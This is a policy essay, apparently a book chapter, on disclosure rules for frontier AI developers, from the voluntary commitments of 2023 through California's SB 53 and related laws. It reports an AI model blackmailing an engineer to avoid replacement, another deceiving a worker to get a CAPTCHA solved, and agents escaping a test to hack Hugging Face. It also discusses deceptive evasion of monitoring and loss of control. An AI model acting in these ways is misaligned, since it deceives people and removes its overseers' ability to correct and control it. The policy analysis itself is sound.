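Mary Graham, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, applied its lessons to AI in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, after the White House announced voluntary company commitments in July 2023. She warns that disclosure rules are political compromises, which companies can shape to suit themselves, and that they may take years or decades to make products safer. Her main example is financial reporting. The laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first produce standardised reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter,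 who was advising President Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". Accountants, auditors and investors came to depend on the system and supported its expansion, and Congress strengthened it after successive crises.

Graham wants AI regulators to plan for this from the start by monitoring how well disclosure works, updating the rules often and enforcing them. Her history is a good reason not to reject a weak first law, but it is less reassuring about how such laws improve. Investors who lost their savings in a crash could still demand better rules, while the victims of an AI catastrophe might not survive to do so. Regulators cannot wait for a catastrophe to show them what the reports left out, so they would have to learn from smaller incidents and near misses, which companies and their staff are freest to keep quiet about.

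## Voluntary disclosure by AI developers since 2023

From 2023 through 2025, no US law required AI developers to publish a safety framework or a system card. Most of what the public learned about the dangers of frontier models in those years came from documents that companies published voluntarily, often after promising governments that they would. The largest developers published a good deal but often left out the information outsiders needed to check it. Companies that missed deadlines or dropped promises faced little more than criticism.

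### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. The sixth was to publish a report with each significant new model, covering the model's safety tests, limitations and effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) committed companies to reporting tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

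The July text applied only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". "Current" could have meant July 2023 or the day of a model's release. Under the second reading, a company that released a model slightly weaker than its rivals' best could skip the report without breaking its commitment. For the September signatories, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

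The commitments set no penalty, and Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A company that broke one risked bad publicity and, if it had deceived consumers, legal action under general law. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. In September 2026, the White House was still relying on voluntary commitments, in an accord with six companies.

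### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several of the companies were from outside the United States, including Zhipu from China, G42 from Abu Dhabi and Samsung from South Korea. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

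The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these plans. AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows a company to withhold information if publishing it would make the dangers worse, or would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the good it did the public. The company should still share the details with its government or another trusted body, "as appropriate".

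Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, stresses that the commercial exception must be proportionate. A company must weigh the commercial harm of publishing a fact against the benefit to the public, and can't withhold it just because a rival would like to know it. He applies this to facts that a company could publish before it trains a model, such as the planned dates, the computing power and the abilities it expects. Outsiders could check these figures against one another, because computing power and the amount of data roughly predict how capable a model will be, though companies may object that publishing them would reveal their costs and release plans. The weakness of the exception is that each company does the weighing itself, and outsiders cannot judge the result without seeing what it withheld.

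The commitments created no inspector and no penalty. They did require a company that changed its approach to explain the change publicly, with reasons.

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). By December, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu, had signed in Seoul and were ten months late. IBM had only summarised its existing governance.

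### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed it. In February 2025, the OECD opened a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* covers risk assessment and incident reporting, among other subjects.

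Companies that take part in the OECD's Hiroshima AI reporting framework answer every question once a year and attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the company is eligible, that it has answered everything and that its links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. If a company gives false information or goes more than a year without reporting, the OECD may remove it from the web page that lists participants. This penalty is mild, but the White House and Seoul commitments had none.

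Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first to report, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Meta and xAI did not report in 2025. The 25 organisations that did were so varied that their reports are difficult to compare; one was a preparatory school in Korea. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, cites reviewers who found the first answers high-level and hard to verify. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) were more positive and concluded that writing the reports had been useful to the companies as well as to outsiders.

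The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models and companies that only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). By the end of November, about 20 of them appeared on the OECD's list of published reports, including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Mistral. The pledge had no firm deadline, so the others had not necessarily broken it.

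The new version still has no questions about which risks companies face or which safeguard addresses each one. As *Unmitigated?* points out, a company could describe its whole process for managing risk without naming a risk. A reader who wants to know whether a particular model could help someone make a pathogen will learn more from that model's system card.

### Grading the White House commitments

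In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. They looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with the other team members.

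The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The 16 companies averaged 64% on the commitment to publish reports. All of them described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received credit for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the others, such as Salesforce and Palantir, are not known mainly for building frontier models, so the public lost less from their not reporting than the low count implies, but Microsoft's failure to report is harder to excuse.

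Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but some may have had good security and preferred not to describe it. High scores can also mislead, because companies that made no audio or images received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

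The study also could not show what the commitments changed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, received the six highest scores, and the first group of signatories did much better than the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments matched the first group's business practices more closely. If so, the commitments mainly described what those companies already did and had less effect on the companies that needed to change.

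The researchers recommend that a company publish a report on its compliance some months after making a commitment. Anthropic already had a web page that listed each of its commitments and what it had done about them. With such reports, the companies could easily have supplied the evidence that the researchers had to look for in hundreds of documents.

### Are companies becoming less open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the California report cited, scores developers on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of their models. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), put it at about 40.

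These averages are not strictly comparable. In 2024, the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and much of the improvement came from information that companies first published in those reports. In 2025, they changed the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. xAI tied for the lowest score. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six points or fewer, which the new indicators alone might explain.

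Other companies fell much further. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI lost 14 points and Mistral 37, while Meta fell from 60 to 31. Some had also stopped publishing specific facts. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025. This is better evidence that disclosure declined than the averages, because it does not depend on how the researchers chose their indicators.

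IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can be very open and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do the two companies that came closest to it. The index's five Frontier Model Forum members, which include the developers whose models raise the most concern about catastrophe, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. A company with that attitude will publish about as much as its rivals, so it will publish less if they do.

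Much of the index covers topics such as training data, energy use and economic effects, so a lower score does not mean a company is hiding dangers. Companies usually publish their risk tests, but with too little detail about the method for outsiders to repeat them. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release.

### What the safety frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

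This standard is demanding for such a young field, and one of the researchers had led the work that defined it. SaferAI therefore also calculated the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. That score was 54%, three times the median, so companies could have promised considerably more using practices that already existed.

The wording of the frameworks is a bigger concern than the totals. Many thresholds rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable test. Companies often write that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, so nobody could show that they broke their word by continuing. They rarely make clear who would decide. Most make almost no commitment to search for dangers they have not yet thought of.

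Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change and explain why it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But if every developer had such a clause, one release without adequate safeguards could lead them all to weaken theirs.

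SaferAI graded documents, not behaviour, so a company with a poor framework might still be careful in practice. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, uses a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety work as a whole. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. No company received better than a D for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control. These grades rely more on judgement than SaferAI's scores do, but both indicate that even the most open companies have published little about how they would handle a model much more dangerous than today's.

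### Late and missing system cards

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a system card. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared about three weeks later. The public had been using the model in the meantime, and the experimental label did not make it any safer. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

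OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not a frontier model. This was a reasonable position, since OpenAI had more capable models, but a weaker model can still have new abilities or worse safeguards. The public had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4.1 raised no new concerns.

The clearest lapse was xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, presented the model as the most intelligent in the world. Staff at rival companies publicly criticised xAI. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a card until late August. It had also missed its own May deadline for finalising its safety framework.

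There is no evidence that any of these models caused a catastrophe or that its developer was hiding an alarming result. But each company decided for itself whether its promise applied, and customers used the model before outsiders could read about the tests. The delays became news mainly because developers normally published a card, so journalists and competitors expected one and noticed when a company failed to publish it on time.

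### System cards that went further than the promises

OpenAI published a detailed system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. It described a test in which the model pretended to have impaired vision so that a human worker would solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. This was one of the first public examples of a model deceiving someone to complete a task.

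Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. In one test, the model learned from fictional emails that an engineer was about to replace it and that the engineer was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. The system card also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because of its tendency to deceive. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, including unfavorable ones.

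No law required these disclosures, and a report of blackmail is bad publicity. But the cards probably helped these companies recruit safety researchers and be taken seriously by governments. A developer that cares less about these benefits has less reason to be as candid.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Other developers used the policy as a template, and the Seoul commitments included a similar promise.

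Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to stop. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the strictest safeguards to the second category.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said the thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected, because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. It had hoped its policy would lead governments to act, but they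 had done less than it wanted. It also doubted any company could achieve the highest level of security without government help.

These are serious reasons, and the first may be correct. But Anthropic's competitors were already well known in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would be expensive, which is also when a company is most likely to have a plausible argument for continuing.

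Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons for the change, as the Seoul commitments require, whereas SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. But the policy itself is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds.

Anthropic's rewritten safety policy commits it to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals, so outsiders now receive more information about its models than they did under the old policy. But the company no longer promises to stop development at a specified point regardless of what its rivals do.

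### Did voluntary disclosure prepare the way for law?

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point out that companies wrote safety frameworks and system cards before legislators required them. California and the European Union both built their rules around safety frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. The companies' experiments showed that such documents were feasible, which made it hard to argue that requiring companies to publish them would be ruinous. Without these examples, legislators in 2023 would probably have written worse rules.

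This does not show that the companies would have published as much without the prospect of a law. They knew from the White House that binding rules might follow and may have been preparing for them, as some Los Angeles restaurants perhaps did. Developers who wanted the eventual law to resemble their existing practices also had a reason to publish early.

Anthropic, itself an AI developer, is among those who have objected that companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures. In July 2025, it argued that a law would ensure that disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". The evidence since 2023 supports this objection, but it consists of a small number of cases. The companies mostly kept up disclosures that had few drawbacks for them or improved their reputation. They were less reliable when publication would have delayed a release or given rivals useful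 information.

A legal duty to publish would have dealt with the late system cards fairly easily, since a regulator can check whether a document exists on the day of release. It would have done less about the vague wording that SaferAI found, because a company can publish a vague framework on time. It would not have prevented Anthropic's rewrite either. A law can require a company to publish its safety framework and report truthfully on whether it is following it, but the company can still promise less unless the law also sets minimum standards.

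## The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

California has made several of these voluntary documents compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, though they still decide what they commit to in it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with shorter deadlines for reporting incidents, and Illinois will also require audits.

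Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's requirements for annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the means to shut a model down. Some business groups still opposed it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that developers would have to spend time and money on "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Newsom himself thought the bill did "a little, not enough", the advocacy group ARI reports in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

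### Who must disclose, and to whom

SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts to train a frontier model. Both the original training run and later fine-tuning count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. The revenue test for a large developer is based on the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer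 or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes harm from information already publicly available in a similar form.

Under the Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The Act does not specify where to set the thresholds or which safeguards are good enough. The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can apparently work under a weaker framework for a month before the public finds out.

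A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

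Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years.

The remaining documents go to the state. The main recipient is the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters.

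| Document | Who must provide it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Material changes within 30 days |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of risk assessments and results | Large developers | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
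| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Urgent incident report | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

The public cannot use California's public records law to obtain the incident reports or the summaries on internal use. The state may share incident reports with the Legislature, the federal government and other agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

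### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report depends on a definition with four parts. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
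4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow. If spies stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft itself under this definition until somebody was hurt. It also would not have to report a break-in by an AI agent that cost another company $20 million but injured nobody, unless the agent had also deceived the developer, so it is doubtful that the Act covered most of the agent incidents of 2026. Only the part about deception can cover a near miss, and the developer is the first to judge whether the model's behaviour materially increased the risk.

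The Legislature followed the advice of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy to start narrow. But there are only a few frontier developers, and a theft of model weights is serious. The Act's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly broader definition, which also covers a theft of weights that only damages property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not extend the developer's duty to report.

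The deadlines are also unclear. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the Act does not define "discover". If automated monitoring flags an agent's behaviour on 1 March, an engineer reads the alert on 20 March, and the lawyers conclude on 10 April that the event qualifies, the report could be due on 16 March, 4 April or 25 April, depending on which event counts as discovery. SB 53 has no equivalent of the SEC's ban on unreasonable delay in assessing cyberattacks.

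If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services, which may learn of the incident up to two weeks later.

### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. Anthropic had asked legislators to settle the doubt over whether general consumer law covers such statements, and these provisions do so. A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

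The whistleblower chapter protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the Act. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

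These protections matter more than usual because so much of the system is confidential. An engineer who sees that a summary sent to the state omits a serious problem may be the only person able to report it. But the chapter does not cover disclosures to journalists, and employees outside safety work must rely on California's older whistleblower law.

Only the Attorney General can seek a fine, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to qualify. By comparison, a drug company that fails to post its trial results can owe the FDA $1 million in about 100 days.

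The fines also apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that raised enough money to train a frontier model would have to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows SB 53. The main difference is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

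The blogger lockestep1776 argues in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that New York's shorter deadline will make California's 15-day deadline irrelevant, because a company that both laws cover must obey the stricter one. This is mostly right in practice. A company that has already written a report for New York has little reason to withhold it from California for another 12 days, though it may legally do so. One state can thus raise the standard for companies based in another, which lockestep1776 considers a reason for Congress to set a single national rule.

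From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits as well as incident reports within 72 hours. The audits are the most important difference among the three laws because they require outsiders to check a company's claims regularly, before anything goes wrong.

California has moved towards audits more cautiously. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. Auditors must register with the state from 2029, may not evaluate their own earlier work and may not have financial interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The state will also certify some organisations that apply to a higher standard. But no developer has to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Companies have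 an incentive to do so because an audit can reduce their liability for harm. Newsom later ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

California therefore has rules for auditors but does not require developers to be audited. Illinois will require audits, but they will be worth little if developers can seek out lenient auditors, as bond issuers did with rating agencies.

### The first year of SB 53

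Early in 2026, just after the law took effect, the Office of Emergency Services had no official reporting system and offered only interim contact details, according to the guide for company lawyers. The Act does not require an official summary of incidents until 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how many reports developers have filed.

Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. OpenAI's framework covers four kinds of risk: hacking, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It describes tiers of danger for three of them. For example, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it can do complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning.

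OpenAI qualifies much of this. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", has not defined tiers for manipulation, and uses the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". These caveats are honest, since nobody has a reliable test for loss of control, but they make it harder to prove that OpenAI has broken a promise.

The first public dispute over compliance, in February 2026, concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as OpenAI's first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that this classification required additional safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against the model deceiving people or sabotaging their work, and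 that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. A regulator would have to show that the company broke its own rule under a reasonable reading, even if the regulator thought the safeguards were clearly necessary.

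In September, the Midas Project alleged three more violations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers under its new framework for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had instead assessed all three under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said that it was "confident" it was complying with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

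This allegation looks stronger than the one in February, at least for loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it makes under its framework. If OpenAI assessed whether its models might escape control, it should have published a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it needs to explain why one was not "appropriate and practicable" for its most capable models. OpenAI could argue that other parts of its system cards covered the same dangers without using the tiers. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

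California's biggest legal action so far relies at least partly on older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

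The older laws have a practical advantage over SB 53, which provides for fines when a developer breaks its disclosure rules but does not mention court orders to make it change its behaviour. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its models, secure its tests and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The fines he seeks are only $2,500 per violation, though a court might count many violations.

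Bonta began a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If his account is accurate, Bonta could not get a full list of incidents more than ten months after SB 53 took effect.

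OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Companies write the standard they must meet

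The disputes over OpenAI's frameworks illustrate a common objection to SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are". Letting developers choose can penalise the more careful company. A developer that promises outside testers four weeks before every release breaks the law if it once gives them only three, while a rival that promises only to consider outside testing can do none and still comply.

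The usual defence of these laws is that legislators do not know enough to write better rules. John Bailey, in *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

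Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI. Their moves show how few specialists are available to the state and the companies, but do not discredit the report.

The argument about evidence is a good reason to start with disclosure, but it is less convincing as a description of SB 53, because the Act does little to help the state verify anything. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a developer, repeat a test or demand the data behind a summary. ARI argues that compliance will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and the first year has largely supported this. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to become better able to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets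 enough information on serious incidents.

Audits would address only part of the objection, because an auditor could find that a company complies perfectly with a very weak framework. The law would also need a minimum standard. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline requirements, and that developers should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that he also wants broader incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and some go well beyond disclosure, but they suggest that the governor no longer thinks the 2025 law is enough.

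### Models that the public never sees

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release, or "deploy", a model. A model counts as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This timing is convenient because outsiders can see when a model is released and check whether it has a report. It also means the report is due when criminals and careless users first get access.

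But the trigger does not cover models used only inside the company, the gap that worried Charnock and colleagues. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. SB 53 would not have required a transparency report on it.

The Act requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use, including the danger that a model will circumvent oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments. Incident reports must state whether the event was connected with internal use. These duties go further than most of the voluntary commitments since 2023. But the public sees none of the summaries, and their content depends on what the developer chose to assess. OpenAI says its framework's risk process applies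 to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. On 22 August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could break through another company's security and compromise confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The proposal would address a real gap, and it is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would have to bear the cost of complying. But a developer could monitor its internal models closely without disclosing what it found to the public.

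A simple amendment would require developers to publish a version of their quarterly summaries, with the redactions that SB 53 already allows. Nobody would then have to decide exactly when internal use begins, which is hard because developers constantly train and test new versions. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that cover internal use, so this is feasible.

### Could the First Amendment block these laws?

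A developer might argue that the state cannot force it to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The closest current case is xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish information about their training data. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025 and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

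xAI makes two arguments that could apply to SB 53. One is that the data are valuable because they are secret. This would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. The other is that the law compels speech and regulates it by its content, so the court should apply strict scrutiny, as PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* explains. Under that test, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail.

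An earlier case brought by X, Elon Musk's social network, should worry California more. A 2022 state law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports probably compelled noncommercial speech. The state had argued that companies only had to describe their own policies, which is also the natural defence of a law requiring safety frameworks. But the court thought the law forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. It made a similar distinction in its climate decision of November 2026.

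Under this reasoning, the test results and incident reports that SB 53 requires look fairly safe from legal challenge. The published framework is the most vulnerable part, because a developer has to explain what it thinks could make a model catastrophically dangerous. California could reply that the framework concerns the safety of a commercial product and that the Act lets the company choose its own thresholds. Critics dislike that freedom, but it may help the law survive, because a rule dictating what companies must write about danger would be easier to challenge.

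Even under strict scrutiny, the state would have a case, because preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest and the Act covers only a few companies. The state would still have to show that confidential reports could not have achieved the same goal.

The challenge to Colorado's broader AI law produced no clear answer. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. In May, according to lockestep1776, Colorado replaced the law with one that dropped the duty of care and the risk assessments but kept disclosure and record-keeping. If a court struck down California's framework requirement, a clause in SB 53 would preserve the rest of the law, including the duty to report incidents, though much of the remaining reporting would be confidential.

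## The European Union's binding duty and voluntary code

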